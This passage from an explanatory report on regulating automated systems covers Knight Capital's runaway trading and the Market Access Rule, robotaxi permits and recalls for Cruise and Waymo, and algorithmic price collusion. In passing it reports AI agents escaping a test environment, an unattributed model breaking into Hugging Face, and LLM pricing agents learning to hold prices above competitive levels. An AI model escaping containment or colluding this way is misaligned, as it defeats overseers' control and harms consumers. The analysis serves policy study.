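McMahon declared the cancellations without legal effect, ordered the government to withdraw the notices and barred it from ending the grants again on similar grounds. But the order came 13 months after the cancellations and did not require immediate payment. One plaintiff, the philosopher Katalin Balog, says her 2025 grant required her to take leave from her teaching job, and the government cut off the money that April. A separate appeal concerned the closure of NEH offices and programmes, according to ACLS's *Federal Judge Rules to Restore National Endowment of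 the Arts Funding* (2026), a statement from the lead plaintiff.

### When a public body's mistake helps someone

In all four cases, the organisation responsible for the faulty system lost. Air Canada paid for its chatbot's mistake, and Quoine was liable for cancelling trades that its failure had set off. The Australian and American governments could not enforce what they had done. Both the private and public rules therefore give organisations a reason to control their programs.

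They lead to opposite results when a public body's mistake is in someone's favour. In *Office of Personnel Management v. Richmond* (1990), a retired Navy employee asked the Navy how much he could earn without losing his disability pension. The Navy gave him out-of-date advice, and he lost six months of payments by following it. He had relied on the advice much as Moffatt relied on the chatbot, but the US Supreme Court ruled against him because Congress had not authorised the payments. If a federal agency's chatbot gave the same advice today, the claimant would probably lose too. The rule is harsh, but without it officials and their software could gain new powers simply by making mistakes.

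An Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), went further. A tax official used a computer template to produce a letter that appeared to settle a taxpayer's debt, including interest, for about A$839,000. The taxpayer paid, and the tax office then demanded more interest. The Full Federal Court held, two to one, that the letter did not bind the tax office, because a decision required a mental process and nobody had decided to waive the interest. On that view, a decision made entirely by an AI system might not be a decision at all, unless a statute treats it as an official's. That would help people who receive unlawful demands but hurt those who, like this taxpayer, rely on a promise.

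## Knight Capital and automatic limits on trading programs

On 1 August 2012 a faulty software release led Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, to trade billions of dollars' worth of shares that nobody had ordered. The trading lasted about 45 minutes and cost Knight more than $460 million. American law already required brokers to block such orders automatically before they reached an exchange, but Knight had not connected its main limits to the software that sent the orders. Automatic limits work even if nobody understands what a trading program is doing, so they suit programs that search for new strategies. But they stop only the kinds of harm that someone has found a way to measure in advance.

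### What happened on 1 August

Knight handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router called SMARS, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent those to exchanges. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), the order in which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) penalised the firm, traces the failure to an old SMARS feature called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. A counter had stopped the code once a customer's order was filled. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of SMARS and didn't test whether Power Peg still worked.

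In late July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme aimed at retail investors. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg. The technician installing the code missed one of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work. From about 8 a.m. on 1 August, Knight's systems sent staff 97 e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these messages as alerts, and nobody acted on them.

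When the market opened at 9.30, the eighth server began running Power Peg without its counter, so it kept sending orders no matter how many shares it had already traded. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven servers where it was working, which switched on Power Peg there too. In total, 212 small customer orders led to 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up owning about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in 80 companies. It had also sold short (sold without owning) about $3.15 billion of shares in 74 others.

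Other investors also gained or lost. In 37 stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for more than half of the trading. The exchanges cancelled trades in only the six stocks whose prices had moved furthest, and Knight had to honour the rest.

### The controls Knight had

Knight did have limits and monitors, but none of them could stop SMARS.

| Control | Why it did not stop the orders |
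|---|---|
| Checks on customers' orders | They came before SMARS, so they could not catch an error inside it |
| Cap on how far an order's price could be from the market price (9.5%) | It did not cover orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, including the 212 |
| $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares collected | Knight had not connected it to the software sending orders |
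| Screen showing the firm's positions | It depended on a person watching, did not display the limits and lagged in heavy trading |

Knight's unwanted positions, long and short combined, reached $6.65 billion in 45 minutes, so they grew by about $2.5 million a second on average. At that rate, a connected limit of $100 million would have stopped the router in about 40 seconds. If losses had grown in proportion to the positions, Knight would have lost about $7 million.

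Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when one of its trading desks mistakenly used test data to quote prices in the live market and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight fixed that system but didn't ask whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. Adding a prohibition each time someone discovers a gap has the same weakness, because it can leave similar gaps open elsewhere.

### How the Market Access Rule works

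The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, usually called the Market Access Rule, in November 2010. It applies to brokers because traders normally need one to reach an exchange. According to the SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010), it covers brokers that let customers trade through them and brokers that trade for themselves.

The broker must first decide how much risk it can accept and set a credit threshold for each customer and a capital threshold for the whole firm. Its systems must then reject any order that would take the total over either threshold, has an unreasonable price or size, or looks like a duplicate. These checks must happen before the order reaches the market, so a screen that shows positions afterwards is not enough.

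The broker must keep these controls under its own "direct and exclusive control", according to the financial software company DFIN (2026). Before the rule, some customers traded under a broker's identification without adequate checks. JD Supra's *SEC Issues FAQs on Rule 15c3-5 for Broker Dealers with Market Access* describes a narrow exception that lets a broker hand some of the legal compliance controls to a client that is itself a broker, if the client is better placed to run them and is not trading for its own account.

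Finally, the broker must review its controls at least once a year, and its chief executive must certify that they comply with the rule. Knight's chief executive certified only that the firm had "processes" to comply, not that its controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error the chief executive had not noticed, but still treated it as a violation.

The rule avoids the problem of intent that makes the hacking law hard to apply to AI agents. The SEC found that Knight broke the rule "willfully", but in securities law this means only that the firm knew what it was doing, not that it knew it was breaking a rule. The SEC did not have to show that Knight wanted the trades or that SMARS had a purpose. The rule requires controls to be "reasonably designed", a standard that resembles negligence, except that the SEC can act before anyone has suffered a loss.

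### An order stream meets a threshold

Suppose a broker gives a trading program a capital threshold of $10 million. The broker adds purchases and short sales together and counts orders as soon as the program sends them. The program then tries to send five orders:

| Order | Value | Total if accepted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy shares in A | $4 million | $4 million | Sent |
| Sell shares in B short | $3 million | $7 million | Sent |
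| Buy shares in C | $2.5 million | $9.5 million | Sent |
| Buy shares in D | $1 million | $10.5 million | Rejected |
| Buy shares in E | $0.4 million | $9.9 million | Sent |

The check requires only the value of each order and a running total. It works the same way whether the program is following a fixed formula, has learned a strategy its makers can't explain, or is malfunctioning as SMARS did. Unlike the court in B2C2's case, the broker doesn't have to ask what the programmer knew.

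Hard limits suit exploratory systems because a firm that cannot list every acceptable strategy can still decide how much it is willing to lose. A limit might block the best trade of the day, but the firm can review the rejected order and raise the threshold. The program can still try any strategy that stays under the threshold.

Someone still has to decide whether to add short sales to purchases or subtract them. If the broker had subtracted them, the first three orders would have come to $3.5 million, and the fourth would have gone through. Knight's final positions would have totaled $350 million by this method instead of $6.65 billion.

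The threshold also works only if the program has no other way to reach the market. Stock exchanges help by refusing orders from anyone without authorised access. By contrast, the operators of the servers that OpenAI's agents reached outside their test environment had no reason to check with OpenAI first. A shopping agent with several payment methods would also be harder to contain than a trading program, unless every payment counted towards the same limit.

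### The EU's duty to cancel everything

EU rules that have applied since January 2018 require firms that trade by algorithm to have a "kill functionality". Under Article 12 of Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm must be able to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders across the trading venues it uses. The regulation also requires automatic limits on the price, value and volume of orders, and on the number of messages a firm sends.

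Being able to cancel orders would not have been enough for Knight, because its orders were becoming completed trades while staff looked for the cause. Knight also needed to stop SMARS from sending new orders, but staff had no procedures for deciding when to disconnect a faulty system. A government order to shut down an AI model would likewise achieve little if the developer had no quick way to carry it out.

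Another part of the EU regulation would have been better at stopping Knight's program. It requires firms to limit how many times an algorithm can repeat a strategy, and the system must switch itself off at that limit until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A program that kept filling the same customer's order would soon have reached the limit and shut off, even if nobody had noticed the problem.

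Such problems continue in Britain, which kept similar rules after leaving the EU. Jakubowski (2026) reports in *FCA warns banks over trading controls and T+1 settlement risks* that in November 2026 the Financial Conduct Authority told banks to strengthen their algorithmic trading controls after finding failures that had led to unintended trading positions.

### Penalties since Knight

Knight agreed to pay $12 million in October 2013, in what the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule. It also had to hire an independent consultant to review its software and controls, and to adopt the consultant's recommendations or agreed alternatives. The penalty was less than 3% of what Knight had already lost. A larger fine might not have deterred Knight much more, since it already had a strong financial reason to prevent the accident and had overlooked the danger. The duty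 to review controls seems more useful, because it can make a firm look for faults it doesn't know about.

The SEC penalized Liquidnet, which runs private trading venues for large investors, although no customer appears to have exceeded a credit threshold. The SEC's *In the Matter of Liquidnet, Inc* (2025) found that Liquidnet had nearly always given certain customers a default threshold of $1 billion, whatever their finances. Its systems also failed to add new orders to earlier ones properly, so they would have accepted a $125 million order from a customer who had already traded $900 million. Liquidnet knew about the fault by 2020 and fixed it in early 2023. It paid $5 million, according to Reuters' *Liquidnet pays $5 million fine to settle US SEC charges over controls* (2025), although this also covered failures to protect customers' confidential information. Like Knight, it settled without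 admitting or denying the findings.

Exchanges can also enforce the rule against their members. In 2026 Nasdaq Texas fined TD Securities $85,000 for controls that were inadequate from at least November 2021 to April 2026 (FX News Group's *Nasdaq Texas fines TD Securities (USA) LLC for alleged rule violations*). One limit stopped an order only if it exceeded five times a stock's average daily trading volume. The firm later lowered the threshold to 30% of the daily average. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* adds that a firm TD had absorbed told four regulators in 2023 that it had fixed this limit or was fixing it, but it had not.

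TD's case also involved "soft blocks", which pause an order until a trader decides whether to release it. Because the trader can release the order, a soft block is not a hard limit, and it may be little better than a warning if traders routinely release orders. The firm had no proper system for recording and reviewing traders' decisions until July 2025.

These cases show that requiring firms to set a limit does not ensure that the limit is sensible. A regulator can't easily set one limit for every firm, because $10 million might be trivial for a large bank and ruinous for a small broker, but it can ask firms to explain the limits they choose. FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulatory body, fined one firm partly because it had no records explaining its thresholds, some of which appeared too high to be useful (FindKnowDo's *FINRA Fines Firm Over Deficient Documentation on Risk Controls*).

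### Harm within the limits

A capital threshold protects the broker from losses it can't afford, but a small order can crash a stock's price without reaching any sensible threshold. In January 2023, a broker's program sent an order to sell 140,000 shares priced at $0.13 each, worth about $18,000. The order was nearly four times the stock's average daily volume, and the price fell to $0.0002 in under a minute. The broker had a volume limit that should have paused the order, but a coding error let the order skip it, according to FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles With Nasdaq Over Coding Error That Crashed a Stock*.

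Manipulation is harder to stop because the individual orders can look normal. In spoofing, a trader places orders it intends to cancel, to create a false impression of demand. The program with the $10 million threshold could place $3 million of buy orders, sell $100,000 of shares as the price rose and then cancel the buy orders, without its total ever exceeding $3.1 million. Honest traders also cancel orders all the time, so spoofing is distinguished mainly by the trader's intent. A program that learned this pattern because it was profitable might not have any intent that a court would recognise.

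The Market Access Rule requires controls designed to ensure compliance with all regulatory requirements, including the ban on manipulation. Brokers look for manipulation partly through alerts that staff review after the trading, but these alerts have limits. FINRA (2026) found that Great Point Capital, a Chicago broker, had set its spoofing alerts so narrowly that they excluded some potentially manipulative trading. Junior compliance staff could also close alerts without anyone reviewing their decisions. In April 2026, the firm agreed to a $250,000 fine for these and other failures.

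Small harms can also add up without any order breaching a limit. If a broker's program made customers pay one cent too much per share, it would cost them $1 million over 100 million shares without putting the broker's own capital at risk. A regulator could limit the average overcharge, but only after someone had thought to compare the prices customers paid with the best ones available. Pricing programs can similarly keep prices high while staying within every numerical limit.

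Numerical limits cannot prevent some other harms. Liquidnet let employees see confidential customer trading information they did not need, and a limit on orders could not have prevented this because no order was involved. A firm can prevent it by blocking access to the records, which is still a hard limit. But a block of this kind would not stop an agent from lying to a seller in an ordinary e-mail. To catch the lie, a control would have to interpret the message and check whether it was true.

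## Driverless cars: permits, recalls and traffic offences

A driverless car can break the law without exceeding any numerical limit, for example by passing a school bus that has stopped to let children off. California controls these cars mainly through permits. Its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can narrow or suspend a permit within days, without proving that anyone meant harm or was careless. The DMV suspended the permits of General Motors' Cruise in 2023 and barred Alphabet's Waymo from the state's freeways in November 2026. Both orders took effect immediately, whereas Waymo's software updates after earlier incidents did not solve the problem. Most AI agents on the internet need no permit that a regulator could suspend.

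In California, a company needs the DMV's permission to run cars without a driver, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC) must approve passenger services. Expansion also needs approval. Waymo applied on 28 January 2026 to serve more of the state and use a new vehicle, and received approval on 14 August (CPUC, 2026). The federal regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), does not license robotaxis but can investigate defects and order recalls.

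### What Cruise's car did and what Cruise reported

On 2 October 2023 a hit-and-run driver struck a woman crossing a street in central San Francisco (KTVU's *Cruise fined $500,000 for filing false report about driverless car dragging pedestrian* (2024)). The impact threw her in front of a driverless Cruise car, which braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then wrongly classified the collision as a side impact, and the car started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

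Cruise's staff met regulators the next day and did not mention the dragging. They tried to show a video that included it, but a law firm that Cruise later hired found that a poor internet connection had probably kept regulators from seeing it clearly. The DMV said it first saw the dragging when it obtained the full video ten days after the meeting. Cruise's written report to NHTSA also left out the dragging.

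| Date | Consequence | Amount | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 October 2023 | DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless testing and service | None | The car's conduct and what Cruise told the DMV |
| November 2023 | Recall of 950 cars | None | The car's conduct |
| June 2024 | State penalty from the CPUC | $112,500 | What Cruise told the CPUC |
| September 2024 | Federal penalty from NHTSA | $1.5 million | Incomplete crash reports |
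| 14 November 2024 | Criminal settlement with federal prosecutors | $500,000 | A false report to NHTSA |
| 10 December 2024 | GM stopped funding the robotaxi business | Over $10 billion spent since 2016 | GM cited costs and competition |

The three penalties total about $2.1 million, and all were for what people at Cruise said or left out. No agency fined the company for dragging the woman, although Cruise reportedly paid her between $8 million and $12 million in a private settlement.

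In the criminal case, prosecutors charged Cruise with providing a false record "with the intent to impede, obstruct, or influence" the investigation, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California in *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. People had prepared the report, so prosecutors did not have to establish the software's state of mind, a difficulty they would face over the Hugging Face intrusion. Under the settlement, they agreed not to pursue the charge if Cruise met certain conditions for three years. The conditions included annual reports to prosecutors and a safety compliance programme, according to RetailWire's *GM's Self-Driving Car Company Cruise Admits To Submitting False Report* (2024).

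The suspension hurt Cruise far more than the fines did. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide two days later and never resumed a driverless passenger service. We can't be sure that the suspension ended the business, since GM might have given up on an expensive project anyway. The case also shows that a valuable permit gives a company more reason to hide a bad crash. A regulator that relies on companies' reports therefore needs severe penalties for false ones, and $2.1 million was small compared with GM's investment.

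### How a recall changes every car at once

American law requires a manufacturer that finds a safety defect to notify NHTSA and fix the defect free of charge. In an ordinary recall, owners have to take their cars to a dealer, and many never do. A robotaxi company owns or controls its whole fleet and can send new software to every car. A successful update therefore corrects all the robotaxis, whereas punishing a human driver for illegally passing a stopped school bus does not correct other drivers.

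Waymo used this method after its cars repeatedly passed school buses that had their red lights flashing or stop arms out. It finished installing new software on 17 November 2025 and notified NHTSA of a recall on 10 December. The recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to the NTSB, a federal agency that investigates transport accidents. The filing put Waymo's remedy on record so that NHTSA could later check whether it had worked. It did not change how the cars drove, because they already had the update.

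The school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 violations by Waymo taxis passing school buses by late November 2025. Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems* reports that five came after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November to reassure it about software updates. By January 2026 the district's count was 23, and a spokesperson said that violations had continued after the recall (Education Week, 2026).

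On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to find out whether the remedy was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the update was complete, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The total is not public (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026). Waymo says it has had no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026). That period includes the summer holidays, when few school buses run, and a car can pass a bus without getting a citation.

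Without the total, it is hard to judge how badly the update failed. If Waymo's cars had passed ten buses in the three months before the update, and the update had halved the rate, they would have passed another 20 over the following year. Two-thirds of the incidents would have come after the update, even though it had reduced the rate. Still, Waymo had said that its fixes were sufficient, and had used that claim to justify keeping its cars on the road near schools.

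Austin's schools asked Waymo not to operate while children were travelling to and from school, but Waymo refused, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The district could only ask, because it did not issue Waymo's permission to operate.

### Waymo's removal from California's freeways

California's DMV was in a stronger position when Waymo's cars started driving into freeway construction zones. After incidents in the spring of 2026, Waymo paused its freeway service and in June recalled 3,871 vehicles (eWeek's *Waymo Pulls Nearly 4,000 Robotaxis From Freeways After Recall*). It resumed the service later that year, and on 5 November three of its cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101, south of San Francisco. The next day another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic on Interstate 280, and an officer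 had to swerve in front of it (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*).

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo from operating driverless cars on any California freeway. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has taken "effective corrective actions", according to Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The DMV acted within six days of the Highway 101 incident, while Amazon needed 125 days to get its injunction against Perplexity. Amazon also had to prove that it would suffer harm, whereas Waymo must now prove that its cars are ready to return.

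A ban on freeways is also easier to apply than a correction to how the cars drive. The June recall depended on software recognising every kind of lane closure. Keeping a car off freeways requires only a map, so it works even if nobody knows why the car misread the cones. A broker's capital threshold is similar in this respect.

The DMV's authority ends at the state border, but Waymo stopped driverless freeway trips in its other markets too. The motoring journalist Stephen Rivers (2026) reported on 30 November, in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, that Waymo had issued two recalls, each covering its entire fleet of 4,488 cars. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, which they had done in eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. Waymo is responding to this problem for now by keeping its cars off freeways. The other recall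 was for cars that failed to stay stopped when police used hand signals.

Waymo says its cars have 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that is also true on freeways, such bans will make some passengers less safe when they switch to ordinary taxis. But the figure is an average over all of Waymo's driverless trips and doesn't measure the danger its cars pose to road workers, who never agreed to take part.

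### A traffic offence with no driver

In September 2025, police in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car after an illegal U-turn but had no driver to fine. The department said its "citation books don't have a box for 'robot'" (Har, 2025, *California police pull over a self-driving Waymo for an illegal U-turn*). Traffic law has the same gap as the hacking law because it also assumes that a person committed the act.

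Parking tickets don't have this problem because they go to the vehicle's owner. Gazetteer SF's *Waymo has been slapped with more than 8,300 parking tickets* (2026) reports that San Francisco gave Waymo 4,178 tickets in 2025 and another 4,131 by 19 July 2026. The fines came to nearly $1 million, about $120 each. Waymo received only 589 tickets in 2024. Its service has grown a great deal since then, but fines of this size don't seem to worry the company much.

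Since 1 July 2026, police in California have been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance when they see what they believe is a moving offence by a driverless car. The officer can leave the notice in the car, hand it to a company representative at the scene or send it to the company. According to the California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), the company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if the officer believes the car put someone at risk of injury and asks for a priority review. A company that misses the deadline can lose its permit or have it restricted.

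The notice carries no fine. While the rules were still a proposal, San Francisco's transport agency, the SFMTA, noted that notices would replace the fines and penalty points human drivers face. It wanted officers to be able to issue one as easily as an ordinary ticket, since extra paperwork could discourage them. I think the lack of a fine matters less than it might seem, since the parking fines appear to have achieved little, but a notice will deter a company only if the DMV acts on it.

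The DMV also relies on the accused company to pass on each notice. After the Cruise case, that looks like a weakness, although the officer who wrote the notice can reveal that the company failed to pass it on. The DMV does not appear to have published how many notices police have issued since July. Its spokesperson attributed the November freeway ban to the incidents themselves and the failure of earlier corrections, not to notices.

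The 2024 statute behind the notices also lets emergency officials tell a company to clear an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its cars to leave or avoid it. California will also penalise companies whose cars block first responders for more than 30 minutes, according to Moon (2026), in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders*.

### What software agents lack

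Anyone who sees a robotaxi enter a construction zone can read its number plate, and its permit names the company responsible. Software agents often have no equivalent of a number plate. Hugging Face announced its break-in without knowing which model was behind it, and Perplexity declined to make Comet identify itself to Amazon. Most commercial agents have a known company behind them, so identifying the operator is mainly a problem with agents that people run on their own computers using freely available software.

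Robotaxi companies must also report crashes to NHTSA, and Cruise's false report led to a criminal charge. AI developers have narrower reporting duties. A California law passed in 2025 requires developers of the most advanced models to report critical safety incidents. It defines these mainly by death, injury or catastrophic risk, so a break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not count. California's Attorney General complains that OpenAI won't give details of all its incidents, whereas the DMV could restrict a robotaxi company's permit for withholding a required report.

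The biggest difference between driverless cars and AI agents is the permit. An American company generally needs no permit to release an agent onto the internet, so regulators have none to suspend, although governments have some powers to order a general-purpose AI model withdrawn. Registration under the proposed AI AGENT Act would be the closest equivalent. A permit is worth keeping only if it is difficult to operate without one. Police can stop a robotaxi that has no permit, but an agent without one could keep working wherever websites and payment companies failed to check for it.

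A permit for an exploratory system could list the computers and accounts it may use and leave its methods open, much as Waymo's permit now excludes freeways without prescribing how its cars should steer. Waymo's cars do not look for ways to leave the area their maps cover, but OpenAI's agents found a way out of their test environment, so a permit for such a system would also need to require barriers that the system cannot remove.

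## Pricing programs that learn to keep prices high

Two sellers' pricing programs can learn to keep prices high without communicating, and neither American nor EU competition law clearly forbids this. Both mainly punish firms for agreeing or coordinating, which these sellers may not have done. American enforcers did better against RealPage, whose software recommends apartment rents, because landlords had agreed to give it their private data. A rule against high prices themselves could catch a strategy that nobody foresaw, but it would also penalise some honest sellers.

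A pricing program told to maximise profit may make customers pay more without breaching any of the four limits on an AI system's authority. It may follow its owner's instructions, break no law, need no permit and stay within every numerical limit. A Waymo car that enters a closed freeway lane, by contrast, breaks an existing rule.

### How two programs can hold a price up

Suppose two shops sell similar products that cost them $1 each, and 100 people consider buying every day. If one shop charges p and the other charges r, the first shop sells to this share of them:

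e^((2−p)/0.25) ÷ (1 + e^((2−p)/0.25) + e^((2−r)/0.25))

The formula comes from a well-known set of simulations published in 2020, which *Algorithmic Collusion Without Deterrence* (Lopes de Moraes and De Losso, 2026) repeated. Under this formula, a shop that cuts its price gains customers, but some people stay with the more expensive shop and others buy nothing.

| Shop A's price | Shop B's price | A's daily profit | B's daily profit |
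|---|---|---|---|
| $1.47 | $1.47 | $22.17 | $22.17 |
| $1.93 | $1.93 | $33.75 | $33.75 |
| $1.66 | $1.93 | $41.35 | $19.78 |

The competitive price is $1.47, because at that price neither shop can gain by changing its price alone. A single owner of both shops would charge $1.93. At that price about 27 of the 100 people buy nothing, compared with about 6 at $1.47.

If both shops charge $1.93, A can make an extra $7.60 by cutting its price to $1.66 for a day. But if B reacts and both shops charge $1.47 the next day, A earns $63.52 over the two days, less than the $67.50 it would have earned if both had stayed at $1.93.

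A program can discover this by trial and error. In Q-learning, the program keeps a table that estimates, for every combination of yesterday's prices, the long-run profit from charging each possible price today. At first it mostly picks prices at random, but it gradually shifts to choosing the price with the highest estimate. After each day, it updates the estimate for the price it charged, moving it 15% of the way towards that day's profit plus 95% of the best estimate for the following day.

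If both shops always charge $1.93, A's estimate for that price settles at $33.75 ÷ 0.05 = $675. A one-day cut would be worth $41.35 + 0.95 × $675 = $682.60 if B ignored it, so A's program would cut. If the cut instead led both shops to charge $1.47 the next day before returning to $1.93, it would be worth only $41.35 + 0.95 × $22.17 + 0.95² × $675 = $671.60. A's program would then keep charging $1.93, although nobody had told it to avoid price cuts or cooperate with B.

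### What the experiments found

In the 2020 simulations by Emilio Calvano and three other economists, two Q-learning programs chose among 15 prices and ended up with about 85% of the extra profit a monopolist would make. When the economists forced one program to cut its price for one period, the other cut its price too, and then both prices recovered. The economists interpreted this as a system of rewards and punishments.

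*Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that these programs needed about a million periods to learn, which would take more than a century if prices changed every hour. In the same paper, more advanced algorithms sometimes learned to collude much faster.

In a 2024 study, Stephanie Assad and colleagues examined a real market, German petrol stations. They didn't know which stations used pricing software, so they inferred this from sudden changes in behaviour, such as faster reactions to rivals' prices. Profit margins rose only at stations with local competitors. Where there were just two stations, margins rose only if both appeared to have adopted the software. These results fit the simulations, but they don't show what the software had learned.

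*Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) tested language models in the same simulated market. Two agents running GPT-4 set prices for 300 periods. Each could see both sellers' past prices, its own sales and profits, and notes it had written for itself. The agents were instructed to maximise long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation, and the agents could not message each other.

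The researchers ran the test 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. In the first set, they warned the agents not to undermine profitability. In the second, they reminded the agents that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales. Prices were above the competitive level with both sets. They averaged $1.69 on the scale of the example with the second set and were higher with the first, which also brought profits close to a monopolist's. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the test with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions, and the average price was $1.79.

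The agents' notes help explain why. Some mentioned wanting to avoid price wars, so the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's plans with such a sentence. The agent then charged about 4 cents more on average. An owner could easily miss this tendency. ChatGPT said no when the researchers asked whether it would lead a seller into collusion.

Lopes de Moraes and De Losso dispute that Q-learning programs punish price cuts. They trained 1,024 pairs of programs, which also reached high prices and usually reacted to a price cut as Calvano's programs had. But in 960 pairs, a program also cut its price after its rival raised its own, which makes little sense as a punishment for undercutting. A one-period cut was unprofitable in 92% of pairs, as in the example, but the best possible departure from the usual pattern, which the programs had never found, would have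 increased profits by 17.5% on average.

When Lopes de Moraes and De Losso stopped the programs from learning and paired them with programs they had not trained with, 80% of the price increase disappeared. The high prices seem to depend on behavior that each pair developed together. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) found that much simpler pricing software can also reach high prices without threats or punishment. A law that required proof of punishment would therefore miss some of the harm.

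### Why competition law has trouble

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against price-fixing, prohibits contracts, combinations and conspiracies that restrain trade. Two petrol stations that watch each other's signs and keep their prices high have not necessarily made an agreement. In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the Supreme Court held that parallel behaviour alone does not prove an agreement. Under *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), courts should dismiss a complaint that alleges nothing more. Requiring an agreement causes much the same problem as requiring intent in hacking law, because the people involved may not have decided anything together.

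EU law is somewhat broader, because Article 101 of the EU's main competition rules also covers "concerted practices", in which firms knowingly cooperate without a full agreement. But the EU's Court of Justice has accepted since *Suiker Unie* (1975) that firms may adapt intelligently to what their competitors do. In *Eturas* (2016), the operator of a booking system sent travel agencies a message about a cap on discounts. The court held that agencies that knew of the message could be presumed to have taken part in a concerted practice unless they distanced themselves from it. Two programs that only observe each other's prices exchange no message that could support such a presumption.

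Courts have a good reason to tolerate parallel pricing. They can order competitors to stop meeting, but they can't sensibly order a shop to ignore its rival's prices, because shops need to know those prices to undercut them. This gap in the law mattered less when people struggled to keep prices coordinated without communicating, especially among many sellers. It is a bigger problem if ordinary language models can do so within 300 periods, although nobody has yet shown that they do in real markets with many sellers.

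Messages between agents would give enforcers more evidence. Fish and colleagues mention an experiment by the company Andon Labs in which AI agents that could communicate colluded. A court would still have to decide whether an arrangement between two programs counts as one between their owners. The American statutes that bind companies to contracts no human has read suggest that it could, at least in a civil case.

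In May 2026 Daniel Glad, a senior Justice Department official, warned that a company has no serious antitrust compliance programme if nobody there understands its pricing technology. This is sensible advice, but a company that ignores it breaks the Sherman Act only if it also makes an unlawful agreement or monopolises a market.

### RealPage's shared program

RealPage was an easier target because its customers had made agreements. The Justice Department's complaint, published in *United States of America et al. v. RealPage, Inc. et al* (2025), alleges that competing landlords sent the company private data every night, including rents after discounts and the number of applicants. RealPage's software combined the data and recommended rents to each landlord. Landlords could reject a recommendation, but RealPage made accepting it easier. One landlord said of another RealPage product that using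 other subscribers' data to suggest rents was "classic price fixing".

The government could therefore challenge two kinds of agreement, one to share private information and one to use the software to align rents, without proving what the algorithm had learned. RealPage agreed to settle in November 2025, and a federal judge approved the settlement in May 2026 (Dixon (2026), in *NC Judge OKs DOJ, RealPage Deal In Antitrust Suit*).

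Under the settlement, as the Justice Department describes it, RealPage may not use competitors' private data when it calculates a rent. It may train its models on private data only if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from active leases, and the models may not identify geographic effects for areas smaller than a state. The company must also remove or redesign features that limited rent cuts or aligned competitors' rents. It must stop collecting private data through market surveys, avoid discussing pricing strategies at its meetings with landlords, accept a court-appointed monitor and cooperate in the government's case against landlords.

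The federal settlement did not require RealPage to pay damages or admit wrongdoing, Fortune (2025) reported. Renters got more from their own class action over the software, and a Tennessee court has approved those settlements, according to Strupp (2026) in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters*. North Carolina was still pursuing its own case after the federal settlement, WSOC-TV reported.

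The American Antitrust Institute (2026), a non-profit that favours stronger enforcement, told the department that the settlement might leave a shared pricing rule in place. It gave the example of RealPage recommending an arbitrary 20% increase to every landlord in a city, which would require no private data. Each landlord could then safely raise rents by 10%, knowing that competitors had probably received similar advice. The institute also objected that landlords may still enter information they have gathered themselves about competitors. The government replied that the settlement fully resolved the problem (Perlman (2026), in *Feds Say RealPage Deal Fixes Rental Pricing Concerns*).

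### Forbidding a method or forbidding an outcome

Most of the remedies so far forbid a method, such as pooling private data. The table applies these remedies and two broader proposals to the two shops. It assumes that each shop runs its own program and sees only the other's public prices.

| Remedy | Would it stop the shops charging $1.93? | Cost to honest sellers |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using competitors' private data | No | Low |
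| California's law on shared pricing programs | No | Low |
| New York's law on rent-setting software | No, it covers only housing | Landlords lose some useful market data |
| Audit of how the program behaves | Often | Moderate: record-keeping and some false alarms |
| Ban on prices above the competitive level | Yes, if the regulator can calculate that level | High |

A stricter limit on data could also stop programs from using competitors' public prices. That would make it harder to match a competitor's discount. It also might not prevent high prices, because the simple software that reached them without threats did so partly by estimating demand as if it had no competitors.

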